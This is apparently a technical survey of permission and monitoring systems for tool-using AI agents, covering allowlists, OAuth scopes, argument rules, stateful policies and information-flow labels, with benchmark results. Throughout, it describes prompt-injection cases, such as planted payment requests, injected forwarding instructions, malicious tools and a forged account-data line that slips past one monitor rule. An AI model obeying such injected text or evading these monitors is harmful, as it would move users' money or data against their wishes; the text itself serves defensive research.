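A tool allowlist names the tools an agent may use, and the harness blocks all others. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited common agent frameworks and found that they included this kind of control but did not, by default, check whether an individual call was authorised.

*MetaPermit* (Ma, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that a list of allowed tools can't handle. A user asks an agent to refund $1,500 to Bob. The agent looks up the payment and finds a note that an attacker called Eve planted in the transaction history to request the same sum. Both payments use the same tool, so the list must either permit both or block the refund.

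Account scopes limit what an agent can do in an online service. Most services grant them through OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets an outside program use someone's account without their password. The user logs in and agrees to certain scopes, each covering a set of operations. The service then issues a token that the agent presents with every request. Because the service enforces the scopes, they still apply if the agent's monitor fails. An individual draft submitted to the IETF, which develops internet standards, describes OAuth as a widely preferred way to give agents access. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, recommends starting with minimal scopes and requesting more when needed.

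A single scope often covers several operations. In *MiniScope*, Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025) counted 79 operations in Gmail but only 10 scopes, and 120 in Dropbox but only 13 scopes. Slack divides its 247 operations more finely, into 84 scopes, yet its standard permission to send messages typically lets an agent write to anyone in the workspace.

Scope names can also mislead. In Google Calendar, the scope for reading events sounds broader than the one for reading public events. Zhu and colleagues found that the public-events scope permits more operations, although it applies to fewer events. Neither scope is therefore narrower overall.

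### Limits on arguments

An argument rule can distinguish the payment to Bob from the payment to Eve. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a system built around such rules. In its main example, a user asks an agent to do the tasks in a particular email. The email asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted to the user's own Slack account, "alice". The rule for posting the summary has five parts.

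| Part | What it specifies | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | Allow or forbid | Allow |
| Tool | The tool the rule applies to | Send Slack message |
| Conditions | Tests on the arguments | The recipient is "alice", and the text can be anything |
| Fallback | What happens if the monitor refuses the call | The agent receives an error message and can try something else |
| Priority | Which rule the monitor considers first | Needed only if rules conflict |

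Conditions can compare numbers, look a value up in a list or match a text pattern. If two rules of equal priority conflict, the one that forbids the call overrides the one that allows it. The monitor blocks any call that no rule covers. In the example, a recent message contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. The policy has no rule for sending email, so the monitor blocks the call and the agent goes on to post the summary.

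Nobody could have written this policy in full before the run started, because the request mentions neither Slack nor the account name. Progent therefore has a model write an initial policy from the request and propose updates as the agent learns more. The first policy permits only a search for the email the user described. After the agent reads that email, the model proposes adding three tools, including the one for Slack messages. After the agent looks up the account name, the model proposes limiting Slack messages to the account "alice".

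A solver, which is a separate program that reasons about logical conditions, then compares the old and new policies. The update takes effect automatically if the new policy permits only calls that the old one already permitted. Otherwise, someone has to approve it. On AgentDojo, 6% of updates needed approval.

In the 2026 version of their paper, Shi and colleagues report that 39.9% of attacks on AgentDojo succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, Progent lowered the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. They also report that the agent kept its utility on both. The agent used GPT-4o, a 2024 model that is much easier to hijack than current ones, so the starting rates are weak evidence of how often attacks succeed against today's agents.

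An earlier version of the paper gives more detail and includes a direct comparison with a tool list. For the tool list, a model chose the tools each task needed before the agent started. These are the results for AgentDojo's banking tasks, in percent, again with GPT-4o.

| Defence | Utility without an attack | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5 | 79.2 | 45.8 |
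| Tool list for each task | 81.3 | 66.0 | 15.3 |
| Progent | 87.5 | 68.1 | 2.8 |

Shi and colleagues explain that many calls are harmful only because of their arguments, so a list of allowed tools must either permit the attack or block useful work. The security results support this, but the utility results are less clear. AgentDojo has only 16 banking tasks, so the difference between 81.3% and 87.5% utility is a single task. Under attack, Progent's utility was 11 points lower than the undefended agent's.

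Much of Progent's advantage on these tasks also came from updating the rules during the run. The attack success rate was 15.3% with the tool list, 9.7% with argument rules fixed at the start, and 2.8% with argument rules updated during the run. On AgentDojo's Slack tasks, updates mainly helped the agent do its work, raising its utility from 61.9% to 90.5%.

Updates can also let an attacker influence the policy, because the model proposing them reads the same outside text as the agent. In the earlier version, which had no separate approval step for broader policies, updates made attacks substantially more successful when a weaker model such as GPT-4o mini wrote the policy. The average task also took 13.25 seconds instead of 4.5, and the model spent nearly all of the added time writing and updating rules. Checking calls against the rules took only 0.002 seconds per task.

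Coarser rules sometimes worked better than finer ones. Agent Security Bench lets the attacker add a malicious tool to the agent's set. In the earlier version, a manual policy that permitted only trusted tools stopped every attack, while policies written by a model let 7.3% through. The model often failed to distinguish malicious tools from legitimate ones because their names and descriptions were so similar. The manual policy avoided this problem because the developers knew which tools they had installed.

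Ma and colleagues object that fixed rules need an entry for every legitimate payee. In their system, a model answers five set questions about each call, such as whether the user's request justifies the arguments, and a short list of fixed rules turns the answers into a decision. No malicious call got through when they tested it with two open-weight models against five standard types of attack on AgentDojo and a newer benchmark, AgentDyn. The operator no longer has to list payees, but depends on the model to recognise the right one. Three of the five answers can depend on the call's arguments, which an attacker may have influenced.

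### Shell commands and rules that look narrow

Argument rules work best when each argument has a clear meaning, like a recipient or an amount, so they are harder to write for shell commands. The coding agent toolkit in *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) has four built-in tools. Three read, write and edit files, and each takes the file's location as an argument. The fourth runs shell commands and takes a single piece of free text, which can name a program, its options, several files and a web address. A rule for this tool therefore has to match patterns in the text.

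A rule that matches the beginning of a command can miss other commands that do the same thing. For example, Claude Code's users can require approval for every command that begins with "git push", which uploads code to a shared repository. Anthropic warns in its documentation that this rule does not catch a push with an option between "git" and "push", and suggests a custom check on the full command text for users who need more certainty.

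A pattern can also permit far more than it seems to. A rule that allows every command starting with "python" names only one program, but that program runs any Python code the agent gives it, including code that deletes files, sends data over the network or starts other programs. The rule excludes nearly all possible command texts but still permits almost anything the user's account can do on the machine. Average target reduction, the measure used for control-flow integrity, can mislead in the same way.

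Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one rule that allows shell commands. 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python or Node, which the article calls "essentially equivalent in practice". The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

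The wording leaves open whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. In the first case, about 97% of the people with a rule had one that allows almost anything; in the second, 48% did. Either way, a large share of the rules people wrote barely restricted the agent. The figures don't show how often this led to harm.

Auto mode, which became the default on most of Anthropic's individual and team plans in August 2026, sends tool calls to a second model that blocks dangerous ones. In Anthropic's tests, this model caught far more dangerous commands than paid testers did. A user's allow rules normally apply before the model sees a command, so a broad rule allowing Python commands would let them skip the check. Auto mode therefore suspends rules broad enough to let the agent run any code. These rules stay in the user's settings and apply again when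 the user switches to another mode.

Narrower rules, such as one that allows only the command to run a project's tests, stay in force. According to Anthropic's documentation, a narrow rule can still let a destructive argument through unchecked, such as an option the rule's author did not think of. Users can suspend all their allow rules for shell commands, but then almost every command has to wait for the model's decision. Rules that forbid a command always apply first, and the model cannot override them.

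Ma and colleagues describe both Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex as combining coarse rules with a model's judgement of individual actions. In such a system, the rules cover the easy cases and the model makes the finer distinctions. Users don't have to write detailed rules, but the system may not always treat the same kind of command the same way.

### Searching for permissions that a task does not need

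Some systems look for permissions they can remove instead of relying on people to write narrow rules. MiniScope does this for account scopes. The agent submits a plan that lists the operations it intends to use. MiniScope then finds the least permissive set of scopes that covers the plan, prompts the user to approve any new ones, and checks every call against the scopes the user has granted.

Choosing the narrowest scope for each operation separately can permit more operations than choosing one scope for the whole task. Suppose a task needs two operations. The narrowest scope for the first permits four operations, and the narrowest scope for the second permits five different ones, so together they permit nine. A third scope covers both needed operations and permits only six. This kind of choice comes up often, since 24 of Google Calendar's 37 operations are available through more than one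 branch of its scopes.

Zhu and colleagues therefore treat the choice as an optimisation problem. Let *x*ₛ be 1 if the agent receives scope *s* and 0 if it does not, and let *c*ₛ be the number of operations that the scope permits. MiniScope minimises

the sum of *c*ₛ × *x*ₛ over all scopes,

on condition that at least one granted scope covers each operation in the plan.

They applied this method to the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to other services and found six that requested more access than their stated functions needed. The table gives the number of operations permitted in late 2025.

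| Connector | Under the scopes it requested | Under the smallest sufficient scopes |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Gmail | 50 | 32 |
| ChatGPT, Google Calendar | 12 | 5 |
| ChatGPT, Notion | 32 | 13 |
| ChatGPT, Dropbox | 44 | 25 |
| Claude, Google file storage | 45 | 27 |
| Claude, Notion | 32 | 29 |

ChatGPT's interface described its Gmail and Calendar connectors as read-only, but their scopes also allowed changing and deleting emails and events. Claude's optional extra permission for file storage also allowed changing and deleting files.

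The search adds only 1% to 6% to the running time. It was also more reliable than asking a model to choose the scopes. Zhu and colleagues tested models on requests they generated for ten real applications. The proprietary models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, found the best set of scopes 70% to 83% of the time, while the open-weight models found it 20% to 34% of the time.

Users still have to approve new scopes. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, users had to approve them for 18% to 60% of requests, depending on how cautious they were. A simulated user who weighed each decision had to give approval about a quarter as often as they would have if every operation needed a separate permission.

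The smallest set of scopes is not necessarily the safest, because counting scopes gives deleting a message the same weight as reading a setting. Zhu and colleagues say developers can choose another measure to minimize. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* observes that Zhu and colleagues do not discuss whether the best solution is unique. If two sets are the same size, the count gives no reason to prefer one.

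MiniScope also offers no protection within a granted scope. If an attacker persuades the agent to send a message to the wrong person, the call is still allowed because the agent has permission to send messages. Zhu and colleagues considered limits on recipients but left them as an optional extension, because they expected users to approve a stream of detailed requests without reading them.

*Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) checks the instruction files that tell a coding agent how to work on a project. An attacker can add instructions to these files, such as uploading data before finishing a task. A model first lists the permissions that the file's instructions require, such as reading a certain file or connecting to a certain server. Aletheia then runs the same task with all of these permissions, and again with each one removed in turn, in a sandbox that enforces the restriction.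 If the finished program passes its tests both with and without a permission, the task did not need that permission, and Aletheia flags the file as suspicious.

The check flagged all 314 malicious files in the test and 3 of 85 harmless ones. It took an average of 44 seconds and cost an average of $0.22 per harmless file. But every test used one model, GPT-5.5, and the same small task, renaming a function in a Python program. The sandbox always allowed basic work such as editing the source code, so an attacker's extra demands were easy to detect. A permission to publish software would also look unnecessary in this test, even though another task might require it. An operator would have to test each file on the kinds of task it is meant for.

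Testing permissions one at a time also has a limit that resembles the composition problem. If an agent has two editing tools, either of which is enough for the task, the test marks each as unnecessary, but removing both makes the task impossible. Shi, Chen and colleagues therefore do not claim to find the smallest set of permissions. Finding it would require testing combinations, and ten permissions have 1,024 subsets, whereas Aletheia needs 11 runs to test ten permissions.

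### Combinations that minimal permissions still allow

*STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) tested eight agents on 483 cases in which every step but the last looks harmless, and the attacks succeeded 91.2% of the time on average. The best defensive prompt lowered the success rate by up to 28.8 percentage points at first, but the benefit shrank sharply as the attacker adapted. The agents included GPT-4.1, which dates from April 2025. Newer models may be no safer, since attacks in Shah and Kathrotia's 2026 tests succeeded more often with each new version of Gemini Flash.

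More detailed argument rules can't remove this weakness if the facts that make a combination harmful are spread over several calls. Suppose an agent can read any of ten files, two of them private, and can message any of ten people, four of them outside the company. Of the 100 ways to pair a file with a recipient, only the eight that send a private file to an outsider are harmful.

A per-call policy can limit which files the agent may read and which people it may write to, but it permits every pairing of an allowed file with an allowed person. To prevent all eight harmful pairings, it must exclude either the two private files or the four outsiders. Excluding the private files leaves 8 × 10 = 80 pairings, and excluding the outsiders leaves 10 × 6 = 60. Even the best per-call policy therefore blocks the 12 harmless pairings that send a private file to a colleague.

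This assumes that the agent reads a file in one call and copies its contents into an email in another. If the email tool instead takes the name of the file to attach, and the agent has no other way to read or send the files, a single call contains both the file name and the recipient. An argument rule can then block the eight harmful pairings and permit the other 92.

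## Rules that depend on earlier steps

Suppose an agent may read private files and email outsiders, but may not email a private file to an outsider. To enforce this rule, a monitor has to keep a record of the first step and use it when checking the second. Schneider represented such policies as automata, which are sets of states joined by transitions. In a stateful policy for an agent, the state records how far the run has progressed, and each transition specifies a tool and a condition on the call's arguments. If a transition from the current state specifies the tool being called and its condition holds, the monitor permits the call and the automaton moves to the next state. Otherwise, the monitor refuses the call.

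A per-call policy is an automaton with one state, so its decision on a given call is the same at every point in a run. The stored bit in the four-tool example needs two states. Tracking an account number that the agent finds during the run would require a separate state for every possible account, so agent policies also save values from earlier calls in variables. If *q* is the current state and ρ is the saved values, the monitor permits a call to tool *a* with arguments *x* when *q* has a transition for *a* whose condition *g*(*x*, ρ) is true.

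### One refund under three policies

Sapien, which Tiffany and colleagues built at Google, enforces such policies. Their example, a request to refund "the person who sent me money last week", shows how the saved values help. Suppose the user's transaction list shows that Dan sent $60, and an attacker called Eve has planted text asking the agent for money.

An allowlist of the two tools the task needs permits any payment to anyone. Fixed argument limits could cap the amount, but whoever writes the rules would have to guess the cap and leave the recipient unrestricted. A stateful policy can take both the amount and the recipient from the list the agent has read.

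| State | Permitted call | Condition | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | List transactions | None | Listed (the monitor saves the list) |
| Listed | Send money | Recipient and amount match a payment received last week | Paid |
| Paid | None | | |

The three policies give different answers to these calls, which the agent proposes after reading the list.

| Proposed payment | Allowlist | Fixed limit of $100 | Stateful policy |
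|---|---|---|---|
| $60 to Dan | Permits | Permits | Permits |
| $900 to Eve | Permits | Refuses | Refuses |
| $60 to Eve | Permits | Permits | Refuses |
| A second $60 to Dan | Permits | Permits | Refuses |

The policy has to compare the recipient and the amount with the same payment. Suppose Eve also sent the user $1 last week. If the policy checks the two separately, the agent could send Eve $60, since her name and that sum both appear in the list. Even if the policy checks them together, the agent could return Eve's $1, because the request describes both her and Dan. Tiffany and colleagues acknowledge that Sapien permits every reading of an ambiguous request. For example, if two people are called Bob, the agent can reply to either.

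Most tasks have more than one acceptable order of steps. Sapien's policies can put steps in sequence, offer a choice between them, allow repetition, or let the steps of separate subtasks mix. For example, a user asks the agent to forward an invoice from Acme and to answer a question from Bob. Both subtasks start with a search of the inbox, so the first search could belong to either. The monitor keeps both possibilities open, each with its own saved values. When the agent proposes to forward an email, the monitor drops any possibility in which that email isn't Acme's invoice. If none is left, it blocks the call.

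### Writing the policy before reading outside text

No person could write such a policy for every request, so Sapien has a model do it before the agent starts work. The model receives only the user's request and the documentation for the tools. It drafts the policy, with the conditions as short Python functions, and then corrects the draft against a checklist. An attacker's email or web page can't influence this step, because the model writing the policy never reads it, but the tool documentation has to be trustworthy.

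The monitor still uses outside text later, when it compares the payment with the transaction list, but that text can only supply values for a condition that is already set. If Eve writes "pay Eve $900" in a payment note, the monitor still checks whether $900 came from Eve last week.

Some requests leave the steps to an outside source, such as "do the tasks on my TODO list" with the address of a web page. Sapien's first policy then permits only one call, to fetch that page, and leaves a gap for later rules. After the agent fetches the page, the model fills the gap with rules for the tasks on it. An attacker who can edit the page can therefore change the policy. Tiffany and colleagues argue that the user has delegated the task to the page, so its text counts as part of the request, and that the resulting rules are still narrower than permission for any call.

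A condition can also depend on a model's yes-or-no judgement, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document. The model receives only the email and the document. If an attacker causes a wrong judgement, the other conditions still apply, so the agent can send only one email, and only to the person the user named.

### What a hijacked agent could still do under Sapien

Most security tests inject instructions and count how often the agent obeys them, so the result depends on the model's resistance as well as on the policy. Tiffany and colleagues wanted to measure the policy alone. They assumed that the attacker already controlled the agent completely, and asked whether the policy permitted any sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal.

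The researchers trusted models only to write the initial policy and to fill gaps from text that no attacker could have changed. They assumed that every yes-or-no check gave the answer the attacker wanted, and that a gap filled from attacker-controlled text permitted every call. They counted an attack as failed if the policy ruled out a tool that its goal required, and as successful if the policy permitted AgentDojo's own example of that attack. If neither test settled a case, they gave Gemini 3.8 Flash the policy and the goal and had it search for a permitted sequence. They judged the remaining cases by hand.

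The researchers paired every AgentDojo task with every attacker goal for the same accounts, which gave 949 cases. They also used Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 longer tasks with more than 600 tools in 32 applications. Toolathlon has no attacks, so they wrote 212 that misuse the tools and data a task needs. In one, the agent is supposed to compile interview feedback, and the attacker wants it to turn a rejection into a strong recommendation to hire. Because of cost, they ran three of the four models on only 20 Toolathlon tasks, with 40 attacks. The table gives the percentage of attacks that each policy ruled out. A model also wrote the allowlists, one for each task.

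| Model | AgentDojo, allowlist | AgentDojo, Sapien | Toolathlon (20 tasks), allowlist | Toolathlon (20 tasks), Sapien |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 86.4 | 93.4 | 30.0 | 67.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7 | 93.2 | 35.0 | 77.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 86.8 | 95.2 | 30.0 | 62.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.8 | 94.8 | 22.5 | 85.0 |

On all 212 Toolathlon attacks, with Gemini 3.8 Flash, the allowlist ruled out 32.4% and Sapien 64.6%.

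The allowlist does well on AgentDojo because many of the attacks there need a tool that the user's task does not. It does badly on Toolathlon, where the attacks can use tools that the task already needs. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, Sapien's stateful policy reduced the share of attacks still possible from 13.6% to 6.6% on AgentDojo and from 67.6% to 35.4% on the full Toolathlon set. The drop in percentage points was much larger on Toolathlon, but on both benchmarks the policy removed about half of the attacks that the allowlist had let through.

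Most of the remaining attacks, 82.1% on AgentDojo and 84% on Toolathlon, depended on the meaning of text, which a fixed condition cannot judge. The agent might write the right file or email the right person, but with content the attacker chose. One attack goal in AgentDojo is only to make the agent say a certain sentence in its final answer. No monitor of tool calls could prevent this because it involves no tool call, and it accounts for 36% of the successful attacks on AgentDojo.

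In another 16% of the remaining Toolathlon attacks, Sapien's language could have expressed a tighter rule, but the model wrote a loose one. Often the policy named the folder or code repository where the agent could write, but not the exact file. On AgentDojo, such mistakes accounted for only 1.8% of the remaining attacks. The other 16.1% used tools for reading, which Sapien often leaves open so that the agent can explore.

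### What the extra precision cost

Sapien had little effect on how many tasks agents completed. On AgentDojo, agents completed one to five fewer of the 97 tasks with Sapien than without a policy, and zero to two fewer with the allowlist. On the 20 Toolathlon tasks, the four models together completed 43 of 80 runs with Sapien and 45 without a policy. The allowlist did worse than Sapien on Toolathlon with three of the models and equally well with Claude Opus 5.

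A finer policy can block less work than a coarse one, because an allowlist has to permit or forbid a tool for the whole task. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to carry out a list of tasks in an email. The model writing the allowlist left out the email tool because the tool could leak data, and the task failed because one item called for a reply. Sapien waited until the agent had read the list, then permitted an email only to the list's sender. Some of Sapien's advantage may come from giving its model a second pass to correct each policy, which the allowlist's model did not have.

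When Sapien blocked legitimate work, the model had usually guessed wrongly about data it hadn't seen. One policy required a booking at "London Luxury Hotel", the name in the request, but the hotel was listed in the database as "London Luxury". On Toolathlon, the agent got past 84% of refusals within one retry. On AgentDojo, only 17 of 54 refusals were followed by an allowed call, because the blocked call was often the payment or email the task called for, and the agent had no other way to make the payment or send the email.

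Sapien's larger drawback is the time it adds. An average Toolathlon task took 679 seconds with Sapien and 548 without a policy, a 24% increase. On AgentDojo's short tasks, the average was 66 to 144 seconds with Sapien, depending on the model, and 12 to 62 without. Writing the policy took 65% to 69% of the time on AgentDojo, while checking a call against the fixed conditions took less than a thousandth of a second. The agent can read its own policy, and on Toolathlon tasks that it completed both with and without Sapien, it took about 20% fewer turns with Sapien.

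### What other monitors remember, and who may widen their policies

Four other systems from 2026 make decisions that depend on earlier steps. They differ in what they store and in what happens when a legitimate task needs a call that the policy doesn't cover.

| System | What the monitor remembers | Who can widen the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Sapien | Progress through the task and results of earlier calls | A model, but only where the request leaves steps to an outside source |
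| Trident | Progress, saved values and remaining uses | The user, within an administrator's limits |
| Agenra | Used-up quotas, looked-up addresses, origins of values and earlier calls | The application that installed it |
| ToolFence | Stage of the task, remaining uses and results from named tools | A separate model or the host application |
| LeanGuard | A record of earlier events and the user's confirmations | Nobody during a task |

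*Trident* (2026) addresses tasks in which outside text legitimately decides what to do next. An administrator writes a root policy that applies to every task. A model then writes a narrower policy from the user's request, the root policy and the tool definitions, without seeing anything from the run. The model can also select templates with blanks for the monitor to fill in later. In the paper's example, a caterer's email asks for payment, and a template permits one payment of at most $5,000 to an account that must come from the company's vendor records, not from the email.

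In Trident, if the agent proposes a call that the task's policy doesn't cover, the user may approve that exact call once or ask for a new rule, but neither can go beyond the root policy. Progent lets a model that reads tool results propose changes. *Trident* compares the two systems on 45 tasks, and in 43 of them outside text determines part of the plan. When the user granted every approval request, attacks succeeded in 7.0% to 41.8% of runs with Progent, depending on the model, and in 3.4% to 4.8% with Trident. When the user refused every request that showed the attacker's account or other target, the rates were 5.8% to 11.9% for Progent and zero for Trident. Trident also completed more tasks under attack with each of the four models. However, Trident's designers wrote the tasks. Trident also completed only 22.0% to 41.4% of attacked runs on tasks where outside text determined which actions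 to take and how many.

Trident also limits how much information from outside text reaches the planning model. A second model reads the text and returns answers from a fixed set, such as yes or no, and the monitor counts the bits of information in each answer. With a total budget of *b* bits, an attacker can choose among at most 2ᵇ courses of action. This bound holds however the models behave, but it is loose: the median run used 19 to 26 bits for these answers alone, and 2¹⁹ is 524,288. In the tests, the budgets were too high to stop anything, so the low attack rates came from the policy, the user's review and keeping the raw text away from the planning model.

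Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, show that widening a stateful policy can break a task that used to work. Suppose an agent has two single-use permissions, the first to delete file B and the second to delete file A, and the monitor always uses the first one that fits. The agent can delete A and then B. If someone widens the first permission to cover either file, deleting A uses it up and leaves no permission to delete B. The agent can also now delete A twice, which the old policy prevented.

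Choosing permissions more cleverly cannot always avoid this. If one permission covers A or B and another covers A or C, a monitor may have to count the deletion of A against one of them before it knows whether B or C will come next. Shivakumar and colleagues instead check each revision before anyone installs it. They tested the check on 51 revisions they had written themselves, and it approved all 21 that kept every old workflow and none of the 30 that broke one. An approved revision can still be unsafe. For example, raising a limit from one email to two keeps every old workflow but also lets the agent send a second email.

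*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) lets a separate model grant a missing permission during the task. On AgentDojo, with the model Qwen3-max, it reduced the attack success rate from 21.2% to zero and utility from 66.3% to 64.3%. It was less effective on AgentLAB, a benchmark of attacks that unfold over many legitimate-looking steps, where the attack success rate fell from 76.3% to 29.4%. A hijacked agent can put its own proposals before the reviewing model, including arguments the attacker chose. *Trident* therefore keeps the agent's proposals away from the model that writes its policy, but the user then has to decide about calls that ToolFence can settle automatically.

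*LeanGuard* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) uses policies that people review in advance, with conditions written using three operators. "Once" requires that something happened earlier, "previous" looks at the last relevant event, and "since" requires that something has held continuously from an earlier event. For example, a rule might require the customer to confirm an exchange before the agent makes it. The confirmation applies only to that exact call and can't be reused. A computer-checked proof shows that the monitor applies the written rules correctly, but not that the rules match what the company wanted.

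LeanGuard's effect on useful work depended heavily on which permissions the agent received. On a customer-service benchmark with written company rules, five Qwen models completed 72.7% of tasks without LeanGuard, 70.9% when it gave the broken rule and a hint with each refusal, and 68.9% when it refused without either. On DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents, LeanGuard cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%. But Sankar and colleagues had given the agents permission only to read, and success on harmless tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. Much of the protection therefore came from a coarse ban on changes. On the telecom tasks, which rarely needed changes, LeanGuard cut the success rate of direct attacks from 55.1% to 2.4% with no loss of useful work.

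### Generic rules on recorded runs

These systems need a policy for each task or each business. A few general rules about earlier steps would remove much of that work if they were good enough for many applications. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) tested five such rules in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*. Each rule requires approval before a certain type of action: deleting or cancelling something, turning off a protection, committing money, sending data out, or changing a setting or device.

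Kekatos and colleagues fed recorded agent runs to an existing program that checks sequences of events against formal rules; they did not run any agents themselves. For AgentDojo, they used recordings of GPT-4o without a defence, including 1,931 successful attacks and 123 harmless runs. At least one rule fired on 70.1% of the successful attacks and 29.3% of the harmless runs. The table gives the percentages for each kind of account.

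| Accounts | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 97.4 | 79.2 |
| Slack | 63.9 | 15.4 |
| Email, calendar and files | 62.9 | 21.7 |
| Travel | 16.5 | 11.1 |
| All | 70.1 | 29.3 |

In the banking runs, the rules caught nearly every attack because they flagged nearly everything. Kekatos and colleagues conclude that rules with so many false alarms can help people choose which runs to review, but should not block actions automatically. The recordings also can't show how an agent would have reacted to a refusal. It might have found another way to finish a harmless task or carry out an attack.

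### Why missing approvals turned history into a list of actions

The five rules look as though they depend on earlier steps. Each one fires when

the action is risky, and no approval came before it.

The policy can distinguish approved from unapproved payments, but the AgentDojo recordings contain no approvals, so the second part is always true. A rule about unapproved payments therefore fires on every payment, and a plain list of risky tool names would give the same results.

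Better record-keeping would not have fixed this, because in AgentDojo the user sends one message at the start and then has no chance to approve anything. In τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, the rules require the agent to ask before it changes anything. Kekatos and colleagues found that the customer gave permission before such a change in 52.5% of its 1,980 recorded runs. The figure was 0.6% in recordings from STAC, the test set of harmful tool chains. The high false-alarm rate on AgentDojo is therefore weak evidence against approval rules in general, including for a bank or shop whose agent does ask its customers. However, τ-bench contains no attacks, so it can't show how many the approval rules would catch.

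Mistaking a tool call for a user's approval can also make the rules miss attacks. The researchers' first version treated any tool with "ack" in its name as an acknowledgement from the user. This included tools with "slack" in their names, so 595 calls to them counted as approvals and turned off the rules for the rest of the run. Correcting the mistake raised the share of successful Slack attacks that the rules flagged from 40.3% to 63.9%. A rule that checks each call separately would not have this weakness, because misreading one step cannot affect its result for a later one.

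### Tying a value to the lookup that produced it

The AgentDojo recordings do contain some useful history, including the names and accounts in earlier tool results. Kekatos and colleagues used it to refine the rule on payments. The generic rule fires on every transfer, while the refined rule fires only if the payee has not appeared earlier as a sender or recipient in account data. On the banking runs, the generic rule alone flagged 79.2% of successful attacks and 44.0% of harmless runs. The refined rule flagged 70.0% of the attacks and 24.0% of the harmless runs. A similar rule for email, which looked for recipients in the user's contacts and calendar, made a smaller difference.

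There were only 25 harmless banking runs with GPT-4o. The generic rule flagged 11 of them, and the refined rule cleared five of those 11. Recordings from other models support the result. Of 700 harmless banking runs in total, the refined rule cleared 75 that the generic rule had flagged. By design, the refined rule never flags a run that the generic rule passes.

The refined rule had a serious flaw, however. It identified known payees by the format of the text, so any line that looked like an entry in account data would qualify. Kekatos and colleagues added one such line, naming the attacker, to the recordings of attacks that the rule had caught. The rule then allowed 94.0% of the 403 banking attacks and 99.0% of the 203 in the email version. The line had to get past only the monitor, not the agent's model. A stateful policy gives attackers this additional target because they may be able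 to write part of the history it relies on.

The fix was to accept a payee only from the response to a lookup that the agent had actually made. The planted line then never worked, and on the original recordings the rule flagged the same attacks and harmless runs as before. A test without an attacker who knows the rule would therefore not reveal that the earlier version is nearly useless against such an attacker.

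Kekatos and colleagues point out that their remedy fails if an attacker can forge a lookup or take over the tool that answers it. An uncompromised tool can also return text that an attacker wrote, such as a note attached to a payment. Agenra and Trident therefore specify the field a value must come from, as well as the tool. In Shivakumar and colleagues' example, the agent may send a report only to the address in one field of one designated directory lookup. If a later lookup returns a different address, the monitor accepts neither address for the rest of the task.

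## Rules that follow data through the agent

A monitor that tracks only the order of steps will block some harmless actions. Suppose an agent reads a private salary file and a public web page, then emails the text of the web page to a customer. A monitor using the stored bit from the four-tool example would block the email because the agent had read a private file first, even though the email contains nothing private. To allow the email, the monitor must track which data went into it. It can do this with information-flow labels, which record the secrecy or origin of each piece of data and travel with it.

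| Email the agent proposes after reading both | Stored bit | Labels on data |
|---|---|---|
| The web page, to a customer | Refuses | Permits |
| The salary file, to a customer | Refuses | Refuses |
| A summary of both, to a customer | Refuses | Refuses |
| The salary file, to an outside accountant whom its label lists as a reader | Refuses | Permits |

### Denning's lattice

The rules for combining labels come from Dorothy Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976). *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies them to agents in three steps.

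First, each tool labels the data it returns. The simplest scheme has two labels, public and secret, ordered public ⊑ secret, where ⊑ means "may flow to". Public data may therefore go wherever secret data may go, but not the other way round.

Second, when the agent combines two pieces of data, the result gets the join (⊔) of their labels, which is the lowest label at least as high as both. A lattice is an ordered set of labels in which these joins always exist. With two levels, public and secret, public ⊔ public = public, and any join that includes secret is secret. A summary of the salary file and the web page is therefore secret.

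Third, the monitor checks labels when a tool call would send data out. Data with label ℓ may go to a destination with label *d* only if ℓ ⊑ *d*. A customer's inbox is a public destination, so the summary cannot go there.

Labels for origin work the same way, with trusted ⊑ untrusted. Anything derived even partly from a stranger's email is untrusted. A system can track both properties by giving each piece of data a pair of labels, such as "untrusted, public" for a web page.

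A label can also list the people who may read the data. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one report, and Ben, Carla and Dan may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both. The join here is the intersection of the two lists, and the agent may email the summary only if every recipient is on that list.

### Why labels spread

These rules work well when a program copies and combines values in ways the monitor can track. A language model mixes its inputs, so its output gets the join of all their labels. Once the model has read one secret file, everything it writes for the rest of the run is labeled secret. The labels then allow and block the same actions as the stored bit.

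As a rough estimate, if each item an agent reads has a one in ten chance of being secret, independent of the others, the chance that its context is still public after *n* items is 0.9ⁿ. That is 35% after ten items and 12% after twenty.

Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) call this label creep in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*. They used a simulation with no language model to test whether dividing the work among several agents would prevent it. In most experiments, each task had 20 tool calls, some of which returned secret data. Each agent took on the label of anything it received or passed along. The researchers measured the share of calls that either returned secret data or ran in an agent that already had the secret label.

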